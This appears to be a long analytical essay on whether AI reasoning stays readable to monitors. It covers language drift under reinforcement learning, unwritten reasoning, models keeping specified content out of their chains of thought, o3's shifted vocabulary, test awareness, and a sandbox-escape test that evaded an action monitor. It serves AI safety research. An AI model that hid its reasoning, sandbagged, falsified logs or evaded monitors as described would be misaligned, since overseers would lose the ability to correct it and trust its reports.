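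The second theorem is that SFT does limit how far a model can drift from human language. The training examples stay fixed, so their distance from human language does too. SFT can only keep or improve the model's fit to the examples, which limits its distance from them. Adding the two distances, with constants to convert between the distributions, gives a finite bound on the drift.

The bound is finite but can be very large. It depends on the largest ratio between the probability of a text in human language and its probability in the training data. A ratio of only two per token multiplies to about 10³⁰¹ over 1,000 tokens. The bound also doesn't measure whether a monitor can follow the text. A model that imitates examples written in a private code is unreadable even though its drift is bounded. If P describes English, a model that switches to flawless French may have enormous drift, but a monitor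 that reads French can follow it easily.

The first theorem also has a gap, because it counts any sequence of models whose reward never falls as an RLVR run. That includes a single jump from plain English to the least human text imaginable, which no real training algorithm would make. The theorem therefore shows that the reward alone doesn't rule out drift, but not how likely drift is or how fast it would happen.

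### Why permitted drift may not happen

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion in *RL's Razor*. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, some by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and some by SFT. At the same level of performance, reinforcement learning had moved the model less from its starting point and had damaged its other abilities less. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards settles on the perfect solution closest to the starting model. In the egg example, that solution keeps the plain wording at 90%.

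The two papers measure distance from different reference points. SFT trains a model to match its examples, which may be far from the original model's behavior. Reinforcement learning has no fixed examples to match, but the model learns from its own attempts, which keeps each change small. *FIPO* (2026) suggests that little may change overall, reporting that next-token probabilities are identical before and after reinforcement learning in over 98% of steps. That is reassuring about wholesale new languages, but less so about semantic drift, which only requires an occasional noun to change its meaning.

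Sullivan and Koller accept that RLVR permits drift without causing it, and they hypothesize that the cause is novelty. When the starting model can already do a task, reinforcement learning only has to make its good attempts more common. Otherwise, training has to discover new behaviour, and new ways of writing may appear as a side effect. If this is right, drift should be worst on the hardest tasks, which are also the ones developers most want to train on.

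### The experiments

Sullivan and Koller tested the hypothesis on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They trained each one on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, five times with RLVR and five times with SFT. For models this weak, easy problems can stand in for difficult new ones. The RLVR method was DAPO, which has no KL penalty to keep the models close to their original behavior.

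They measured drift by how legible the reasoning was to other models. They cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through, and had three other small models guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. A second test instead used copies of the same model from the other training runs to make the guesses. The table gives the difference between RLVR and SFT in the area under the legibility curve. A negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

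| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy after SFT | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Legibility to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to copies from other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, at matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

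Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it often gave a right answer and then kept inventing further questions. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop, and its reasoning remained as legible after RLVR as after SFT. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow. It also became harder for copies of the same model to follow, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction, as would happen by chance in the egg example. A developer therefore could not count on a second model trained on the same tasks to read the first one's reasoning.

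The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it rests on three models and one set of problems. The models also differ in more than novelty. Qwen was also the largest, and the only one that did better with RLVR than with SFT. The readers had at most about a billion parameters, so text that confused them might not confuse a strong monitor. The measure also depends on the order in which a model presents its work. Some of the RLVR samples restate the facts of the question before calculating anything, and a chain of thought that does this reveals its answer later even if every word has its usual meaning.

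The samples are mostly plain English. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and offers a 30% discount. The Llama model trained with RLVR wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", worked out the discount, and correctly concluded that the grooming cost $70. It used "the total cost of the dog" to mean the cost of grooming it. This is a small example of semantic drift, but a careless pupil might write the same thing, and any competent reader who had the question could follow it.

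### The price of preventing drift

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem, the most troubling for monitoring, is that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. They take this to suggest that developers can't keep reasoning readable at the frontier without giving up performance.

The proof starts with the model that has the highest possible reward. It always gives the best answer, so it gives every other answer a probability of zero. People sometimes give those other answers, so by the definition above this perfect model has infinite drift. Mixing a little of it into the best model within some finite drift limit raises the reward. The mixture then has a higher reward than any model within the limit, so its drift must exceed the limit.

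Nothing in this proof requires the reasoning to change. Suppose that people solving the egg problem answer 31 in 90% of cases and 30 in the other 10%, whatever reasoning they write down. A model that reasons exactly as they do, in the same words, but answers 31 more reliably would score as follows:

| How often the model answers 31 | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
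| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | infinite |

A developer who capped drift at 0.14 would lose one percentage point of accuracy, and the monitor would read the same English in every row. The theorem guarantees some loss of accuracy, but it could be too small to notice.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that this still counts as language drift. They say a model that kept the human reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong, but gave the right answer, would be attaching a new meaning to the old words. That is a fair worry about a model that keeps the human reasoning. But a model could also write a correct argument, in clear English, that people seldom think of. The definition counts this as drift too, because it doesn't separate changes in language from new ideas expressed in ordinary English.

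They did not test the third theorem, and the practical evidence is mixed. They point out that when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, its model became more readable but somewhat less accurate. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with small models in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a reward for consistency restored it without lowering accuracy.

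## The case that language is not the main threat

A translator can work only on reasoning that a model has written down. Newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and when told to, they are better at keeping particular content out of the reasoning they do write. On this view, language drift hardly matters, because even a perfect translation would be less and less likely to contain what the monitor is looking for.

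The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, has published two reports on this worry. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight of AI could weaken. They called the chain of thought the most informative signal monitors currently have, but said it was under significant pressure. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason internally, without text, would become dominant. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in the institute's own tests, many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

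### Hard problems without written working

The most striking result in December came from a test in which the institute's researchers had models solve math problems without writing any working. They rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best result from any model tested before it was about 6 minutes. These figures estimate how hard the problems are for people and don't measure how long Astra takes.

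A separate attempt to measure the same ability, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), shows how researchers can turn test scores into minutes. They collect problems with known or estimated human solving times, record how often the model succeeds, and fit a curve that falls as the problems get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs to solve a problem, s sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. The post's main estimate has h = 18.7 minutes and s = 0.554, which give a success rate of 80% on problems that take a person a minute and a half, 50% on those that take 18.7 minutes, and 26% on those that take two hours.

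Astra failed few of the problems, which made its horizon hard to estimate. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets. A curve fitted only to the real short-answer problems gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the curve is so flat that it implies Astra could solve about 37% of sixteen-hour problems without writing out its reasoning. The researchers found horizons of many hours implausible, so they added ten imaginary sets of problems lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every problem in them.

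| Estimate | Problems | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, September | Mathematics | 30 minutes |
| AI Security Institute, December | Mathematics | 40 minutes |
| Real short-answer problems only | 31 mixed sets | 2.5 hours |
| The same, plus ten imaginary sets | 41 sets | 19 minutes |
| The same real sets, minus those Astra had mastered | Fewer than 31 sets | 9 minutes |

In the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a reader objected that nobody knew whether Astra would score zero on two-hour problems. The reader would have concluded only that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. That seems right. The institute's first figure is also weak, because the institute had little time for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

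But even the lowest estimate is a large change. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had an estimated horizon of 3 minutes under the same general method, with a wide margin of error. *Think Fast*, the study that first assembled the problems, had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The gains were also uneven. Astra scored 55% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5, but on sudoku the score rose only from 25% to 31%. On a test that requires a chain of look-ups, each depending on the one before, Astra made no mistakes with chains of up to ten. The argument that a model has to write out a long series of dependent steps still holds, but it now applies only to longer or harder series.

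### How better prediction reduces the need to write

If a model in pretraining gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers usually quote perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and so falls when the average loss falls.

Suppose a training text reads "Five of the three dozen eggs broke, which left 31." The writer did the arithmetic but left it out. A model that gives "31" a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 on that token, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. To get from 10% to 90%, the model has to get better at working out the answer without writing any steps. People often write results without showing how they got them, which is one reason to expect models with lower loss to be better at unwritten reasoning.

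*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a pretrained model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. This correlation doesn't establish cause, because newer models usually also differ from older ones in size, data and design. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how the two measures relate in its own models, as OpenAI has done.

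OpenAI's figures come from the November 2026 study by Wang, Low and colleagues, who looked at four parts of a model's development. They found that lower perplexity and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can increase CoT controllability, which is how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. They concluded that the results indicate models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

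This complicates the hopeful view of language drift, which relies on pretraining to give models a lasting habit of using words as people do. If better pretraining also reduces how much a model has to write, developers may not be able to get one effect without the other.

People disagree about how much of Astra's jump came from pretraining. The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitorability was declining for reasons that did not depend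 on architecture. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but says it did not intend this.

The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) argues that greater general ability can't explain the whole change. On the earlier trend, a model as capable as Astra should have had a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, but the institute's first estimate was 30 minutes. The commentary lists recurrent depth and unannounced changes in training among the possible causes, but has no evidence to decide between them. It also argues that OpenAI's explanation is the more worrying one, because a developer can drop a technique that damages monitoring but is unlikely to choose to make its models less intelligent.

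### Control over the written reasoning

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their chains of thought looked reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 problems from existing tests, adding instructions about the chain of thought. The models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time when they applied to its chain of thought, and 61.9% of the time when they applied to its final output. Models often wrote that they were failing to comply but still did not correct themselves.

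Several of the instructions concerned format, such as using only lowercase letters or leaving out the spaces between words. Others concerned wording, such as avoiding certain keywords or ending each sentence with a given word. None of OpenAI's published examples asked a model to reason in a different language or in a code, so the low scores don't show that a model would be unable to switch to Welsh if asked. A monitor could easily read lowercase English. Avoiding keywords is closer to a real threat to monitoring, and translation wouldn't help with it, because the text is already in English and the keywords are simply missing.

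OpenAI said at the time that it did not understand why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low, and promised to track them in later models. They have since risen steeply. The system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, compares three OpenAI models on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These figures cover only one range of lengths, so they are not directly comparable with the overall scores from March.

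The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have changed direction. In the March study, a small open model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during this training. Tomek Korbak, who worked on that study, later said that controllability had risen during Astra's training, which had not happened with earlier models. He also found that controllability was strongly correlated with no-CoT capability across several generations. One plausible explanation is that a model that doesn't need the text to reach the answer can write the text in any way. But Korbak was still looking for the cause, and the correlation alone doesn't establish it.

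AISI saw the same trend in its December tests, 凤凰网 reports. Recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. A chain of thought that omits such information can be readable without faithfully reflecting the model's reasoning.

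If the text becomes less informative, a developer can still watch what a model does. The December results for this kind of monitoring were also worse than earlier ones. The institute had models try to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its real attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The institute used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

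### Long tasks still need written working

Forty minutes of unwritten work is a lot for a competition problem but little for a job that takes a person a week. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours, and a model can silently do only stretches that would take a person 6 minutes or less. The job has 400 such stretches, so the model has to write something down at least 399 times. If the limit rises to 40 minutes, the record is much thinner, but the model still has to write something down at least 59 times.

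A model that needed to be reliable would have to write more than that. If all 60 stretches had to go right, with no chance to correct mistakes, each would need a success rate of about 98.9% for the whole job to succeed half the time. By the main estimate above, Astra reaches 80% only on problems of a minute and a half or less.

Evidence from monitoring fits this. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically more monitorable. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes a test in which OpenAI told Astra to solve unrelated mathematics problems during other tasks without alerting the monitor. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning that it needs to write down. However, the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, whereas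 a monitor in ordinary use doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

According to the commentary, Astra still needs to write, but that doesn't make its writing revealing. Someone plotting a revolution can keep a useful notebook of train times and never mention the revolution. Likewise, a model has to write down only the parts of its work that it can't do silently, and the decision to misbehave may be easy enough to make silently. Readers of the time-horizon estimate disagreed on this point. One thought that even four minutes of human-equivalent planning was enough to consider whether to escape and which first steps would look harmless. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors if developers were competent, which that reader doubted.

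Nobody has yet measured how much of a harmful plan a model must write down, as opposed to how much of a mathematics problem. But if the notes from long tasks are most of what a monitor has left, being able to read them matters a great deal. These notes are also shorter than they used to be relative to the work behind them, so a translator has less context for checking a doubtful word. If Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis about novelty is right, drift is worst on the hardest tasks, which are also the ones where a model still has to write down its reasoning.

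## How far the reasoning of real models has drifted

On long tasks a model still has to write things down, and a monitor can use those notes only if it can read them. Roger expects that if the reasoning drifts, other strong models will still be able to read it. Schoen expects familiar words to change meaning until a monitor misreads them. The record of real models now covers nearly two years, which is long enough to check both predictions.

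### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The earliest recorded case is R1-Zero, from January 2025. DeepSeek trained it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers reported "poor readability and language mixing", in particular switches between English and Chinese. DeepSeek added training on readable reasoning for its successor, R1. R1-Zero is a useful case because outsiders know what its training rewarded, which is rare for a large model.

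The mixing is less clearly drift. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation, so a model that does so may still be writing the way people do. This question hardly matters for monitoring, since any strong current model can read both languages.

The pattern of the switches also suggests that models revert to the languages they handle best. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that mixing is most likely when the prompt is in neither English nor Chinese, and that it is more common on harder tasks and in scientific and technical subjects. The mix of languages in the written reasoning also mirrors the mix in the models' internal representations. Models other than DeepSeek's switch languages too. *EchoCoT* (2026) reports switches into Chinese, Japanese and Russian in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5.

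### The vocabulary of o3

The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 is much stranger. In a study for OpenAI of o3's training, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared how often words appear in the reasoning and in general web text, and picked out the extreme outliers, which include "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows". 1a3orn at first suspected that the published samples were extremely rare, perhaps one in a thousand, but conceded after seeing the counts that the odd words are very common.

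Counting a word doesn't show what it means, though. According to 凤凰网's account of a podcast interview, Schoen estimates that words like "illusions" and "marinade" mean roughly what they do in English about a third of the time, and he can't tell what they mean the rest of the time. A few words have a recognisable use. The model tends to use "craft" for the step from private reasoning to the answer the user will see, and a capitalised "Myself" for the particular copy of the model running. These are one reader's impressions, reported second-hand, but few people outside the large developers have read as much of this text.

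The words that matter most for monitoring look ordinary. Across five tests of misbehaviour, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common during training, and a growing share of their uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as a grader. Some of this must reflect a change of subject. The charted words also include "reward", which can refer to a grader's verdict in its ordinary sense, and the model was increasingly thinking about graders. On tests of alignment, the share of runs in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that writes more about graders will use more words for them, even if the meanings of those words don't change. But "aggregator" is an odd word for a grader, so a change of subject can't be the whole explanation.

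"Redwood" is a clearer example. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes credited Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with tests that others had written. METR took this for a mistake. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest it may not be, because the model they studied seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In their five tests the word was more common than "OpenAI", and in one of them it appeared about once in every 2,900 tokens of reasoning. A monitor that took the name literally would record a false belief about who wrote the test, and might miss the more important fact that the model suspected it was being tested.

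Most of this text is still partly readable. In one run, the instructions prohibited code, and the model considered whether anyone would notice if it used some anyway. It wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation", then decided to obey. "Vantage" is the wrong word, but the thought is clear enough from the surrounding sentences. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that reading the chain of thought does not directly explain why the model misbehaved in these tests.

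The trends for "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" come from o3 before its safety training. The released model repeats itself more, as Schoen has noted, but the other differences are mixed. The share of runs with reasoning about graders or overseers fell from 54.9% before safety training to 2.7% in the released model in a test where the model could falsify a log, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test that tempts the model to underperform on purpose. A fall like the first would also make "watchers" and "scoreboard" rarer, so the vocabulary would seem to have recovered. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model stopped thinking about graders or stopped writing about them.

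Later OpenAI models share some of o3's habits. Sullivan and Koller reprint a passage from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in which the line "Ear illusions." comes shortly before an ordinary remark about the final steps of some code. 1a3orn objects to counting each such model as new evidence, because OpenAI probably started the GPT-5 models on reasoning that o3 had written. In that case, they inherited the habit and o3 is the only independent case. A critic replied that OpenAI could easily have filtered out the odd passages first, unless nearly every transcript contained some. Neither of them knows what OpenAI did. The objection is still a good one, because an inherited habit shows that drift can last but is weak evidence of how often it starts.

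### Foreign words and shorter notes in later models

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measures the share of reasoning tokens in a non-Latin script. This measure is cruder but easier to compare across models. OpenAI reports Apollo's results in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

| Model | Tokens in a non-Latin script | Per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
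| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

The share in GPT-5.3-Codex is 34 times the share in GPT-5, but it rose from almost nothing, and more than 99% of the tokens are still in Latin script. The meaning of the rise depends on how the foreign tokens are distributed. An average of 0.55% could come from 55 stray tokens in every chain of 10,000, or from one chain in 180 written entirely in Chinese. Apollo's description is closer to the first case. The foreign words often make sense as substitutes within an English sentence, and they become more frequent when the reasoning has broken down into repetitive loops.

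A model could reason in Welsh, in abbreviations or in English words with new meanings and still score zero on this measure. GPT-5 scored almost zero, although METR found the word "illusions" in its reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no sign of steganography, which OpenAI takes to suggest that any evasion of its monitors may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared written reasoning from Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models on competition mathematics, science and code. They can't confirm that this text matches the commercial models' hidden reasoning, though similar text from two open models resembled their actual reasoning in wording and structure.

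Astra wrote the least. On the mathematics problems, its typical solution contained 27 steps, including returns to earlier ideas. Sol's contained 60, Claude Opus 4.8's 96 and Claude Sonnet 5's 136. All four went through about the same number of stages from start to finish, so most of the difference came from side branches and second attempts that Astra left out.

Astra's individual steps were also terser. To check that 420,261 divided by 101 is 4,161, Sol wrote out the multiplication, while Astra wrote "verify420261 /1014161 yes." Because the equals sign is missing, the divisor and the result look like one seven-digit number, which readers could easily misread unless they already know the calculation.

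Astra's text was also the hardest of the four to shrink with an ordinary file-compression program. Such programs work by removing repetition, so a string like "disclaim disclaim illusions" would shrink very well. This means that repetition like o3's isn't what makes Astra's reasoning hard to follow.

Luo and colleagues tested whether other models could use these notes. They gave each model's reasoning on the mathematics problems, without the final answer, to models whose own reasoning was switched off. Every reader could use Sol's and Opus's reasoning with little loss of accuracy. Given Astra's reasoning, strong readers nearly matched its accuracy, but weaker ones fell short, especially Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. The weaker readers sometimes answered incorrectly even when the notes contained the correct answer, but they still did much better with Astra's notes than without them.

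Ability wasn't the only factor, since GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score about the same on these problems by themselves but differed in how much they recovered. Still, a small model used as a monitor to save money may fail on text that a large one can read easily.

### Rewards that pull reasoning towards English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports almost the opposite of reinforcement learning pushing models into obscure languages. Such a push should be easiest to see in a model that starts out reasoning in a less common language. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate the school-level problems of GSM8K into five languages, then trained three small models on the translations with rewards for correct answers. They removed mathematical notation from the reasoning and measured the share of the remaining words that were in the language of the prompt. The table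 gives that share after training, with the accuracy gain in percentage points in brackets.

| Language | OLMo 2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% (+34.3) | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 2.3% (+45.4) | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3% (+39.9) | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 1.4% (+27.2) | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) |
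| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+37.8) | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) |

In seven of the fifteen cases, the model almost entirely stopped using the language of the prompt and switched to English. The authors call this "Cross-lingual Collapse". In the other eight cases, the prompt language's share stayed above 82%. OLMo 2, whose original training was mostly in English, collapsed every time. Accuracy rose by an average of 33 points in the cases that collapsed and 8 points in the others.

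That difference doesn't prove that the switch produced the gains, because most of the models that collapsed had started with very low scores and had more room to improve. Llama gained almost as much in Thai, which it kept using, as in Ukrainian, where it switched to English. The timing in the Ukrainian run is better evidence, because accuracy rose sharply between about step 100 and step 250, as English replaced Ukrainian.

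The mechanism is the same selection that favours shorter wordings under a length penalty. Suppose a model starts with 10% of its attempts in English and the rest in Ukrainian, and answers correctly in 75% of the English attempts and 50% of the Ukrainian ones. If each round of training multiplies a language's share by its success rate, the odds of an attempt being in English grow by half each round. English reaches 14% of attempts after one round and passes 50% after six.

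Harder problems widen the gap between a model's languages and so speed up the switch. After 2,000 training steps on the school-level problems alone, 94% of Qwen's words were still in Korean. Adding harder problems to the training cut that share to 14.5% on the same test. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the Korean share fell from 86.5% to 2.1%, while accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The switch also spread beyond mathematics. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, 71.6% of the words were Korean for the model trained on easy problems, compared with 23.4% for the one trained on the harder mix.

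This is reassuring about drift into rare or dead languages. Suppose the same model reasons in Welsh in one attempt out of ten and gets only 20% of those right, against 75% in English. By the rule above, the Welsh share drops to about 3% after one round and 0.2% after three. Training tends to remove languages in which the model reasons badly, and models reason worst in the languages they have seen least. If the non-English words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning are mostly Chinese, they don't contradict this, because a large model probably handles Chinese almost as well as English.

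The same logic does not protect against a change that doesn't hurt the model's performance. If a model used "scoreboard" to mean "grader", it could reason just as well, so selection would not remove the substitution. The study could not have detected such a change, because it sorted words by alphabet and counted anything in Latin letters as English. The study reports the same trade-off in larger models, but its main experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters on problems that leading models solve easily.

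### Whether the odd text does any work

Developers could simply suppress strange text if it were only filler. If it helps the model reach its answers, suppressing it would cost accuracy.

The evidence suggests that mixing languages has some benefit. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares models that may switch freely between English and Chinese with the same models held to one language, and finds significantly higher accuracy on MATH500 with switching. But holding a model to one language forces it out of its trained habits, which could lower accuracy even if switching itself didn't help. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. It used a small predictor, trained to judge whether each possible switch would help, to steer the models as they wrote. The steered models consistently did better than those held to one language. The paper's conclusion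 that mixing is a "deliberate strategy" goes too far, because a switch can be useful without any strategy behind it, and the need for a predictor implies that some switches help more than others.

It is less clear whether outright gibberish helps a model reason. Sullivan and Koller report that Jose, whose test of R1 was later repeated by nostalgebraist, found that removing the illegible parts of the reasoning considerably harmed performance. They infer that the text is useful to the model, and therefore legible to it. But the drop could have other causes. Removing the gibberish may also remove ordinary working, and the model then has to continue from text it would not have written.

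Some people also doubt the R1 result itself. nostalgebraist got far more legible reasoning from R1 by using a different hosting company. He advises anyone unconvinced to give a hard science question to R1, Alibaba's QwQ and o3, and compare what they write. 1a3orn tried to reproduce the illegible text in several open models and read hundreds of chains of thought, but never got it in a way that seemed natural. Schoen answers that the choice of host can't explain everything Jose found, and that it doesn't apply to R1-Zero, whose own developers complained about its readability. He is right about R1-Zero, though the developers mostly described a mixture of two well-known languages.

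The two sides nearly agree about o3's repetitions. nostalgebraist describes a transcript in which an OpenAI model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. Any calculation those 196 words performed would have been very inefficient. Schoen doesn't claim that the repetitions make the model more capable either.

The repetitions are the most conspicuous oddity in o3's reasoning, but they are probably filler. The words with shifted meanings are easy to overlook, yet "watchers" plainly refers to something, and the model's decisions sometimes depend on it. A developer who removed the repetitions would have a tidier chain of thought but would have solved very little of the monitoring problem.

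### Why Claude's reasoning reads as English

Claude is the usual example of a capable model that still reasons in ordinary English, though this description is slightly inaccurate. Users complain about the clipped jargon in Claude's prose often enough to have a name for it, "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller quote the line "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Any programmer can work that out, and it is much easier to understand than "disclaim disclaim illusions".

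nostalgebraist's case for a readable start rests partly on Claude, whose reasoning stayed legible after Anthropic stopped training on it directly. Schoen's reply combines two suspicions. The first is that the accidental leak of reasoning to the reward system affected every Claude model to some degree, not just the recent ones for which Anthropic has acknowledged it. The second is that each new model inherits a style from its predecessors, because Anthropic begins its training with their reasoning. If both are right, there has never been a Claude model whose reasoning was free of pressure to read well, and Claude can't show what happens without it.

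nostalgebraist doubts that the leak could have done so much. The reward system had no instructions about what to do with the reasoning it saw. Schoen had not expected OpenAI's deliberate training on good reasoning to make o3 more repetitive, so nostalgebraist sees no reason for him to be confident about the direction of an accidental effect at Anthropic. The case for a readable start doesn't depend on Claude either. Even if one ignores Anthropic altogether, nostalgebraist finds o3 far less legible than any other model, and this includes the version of o3 from before safety training, which had no loops.

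The inheritance argument weakens nostalgebraist's case less than it seems to. If Anthropic trained the early models to reason readably and the later ones copied them, then the later ones had the kind of start that nostalgebraist thinks matters. Both explanations fit the facts, and distinguishing them would take a model that started from readable examples, went through a great deal of reinforcement learning and never had its reasoning exposed to a reward. Anthropic has not released one, as far as anyone outside can tell. The practical lesson is much the same under either explanation, because Claude's reasoning has stayed mostly readable for several generations after Anthropic stopped deliberately training on it.

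More broadly, Schoen objects to how researchers react when reasoning becomes cleaner. The newest GPT-5 models he has studied reason in much more conventional English than o3. 1a3orn would see this as a developer fixing a flaw in its training. Schoen would first ask whether the developer had started to reward clean reasoning, because a model trained that way might leave out what a monitor needs to see. Outsiders can't tell from the transcripts, which would look the same in both cases.

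### The outcome of Roger's forecast

Roger forecast that three models from early 2025 would understand the topics in at least 99% of the chains of thought from every ordinary transformer. The forecast period ends in less than a month, and the forecast looks more likely right than wrong, though the evidence is indirect.

A direct test would need about 300 random transcripts from each model, with no failures, to establish with 95% confidence that a reader fails on less than 1% of that model's chains of thought. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of understanding 298 in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁸, or about 5%. 1a3orn read hundreds of transcripts, but they came from several models, all of them open, and the hardest cases are closed models.

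Most of the measured drift is too mild to cast doubt on the forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro can all read both Chinese and English, so mixed languages or the switch from Ukrainian to English would rarely stop them from identifying a topic. Even o3's reasoning usually makes its subject clear, whether that is a survey, a log or a piece of code. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a model to judge which of o3's chains of thought contained reasoning about graders, which suggests that other models can follow at least some of the text.

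Astra is the most serious threat among the newer models, because weaker readers miss part of what it writes. But Luo and colleagues asked those readers to reach the right answer to a competition problem, which is much harder than naming the topic. Astra may also fall outside the forecast, because if The Information is right that it uses recurrent depth, it is arguably no longer an ordinary transformer.

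The forecast is most likely to fail because it covers every model. It would be false if even one model lost 2% of its reasoning to loops, since a loop of "illusions" has no topic for a reader to understand. o3 is the model most likely to have reached that level.

Roger used topic identification as a rough proxy for whether a monitor would work, and the proxy has held up less well than his forecast. A reader from early 2025 could report that a passage of o3's reasoning is about a safety survey and mentions Redwood, but to flag the passage correctly, the reader would also have to know that "Redwood" can mean any test.

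## How well models read rare and dead languages

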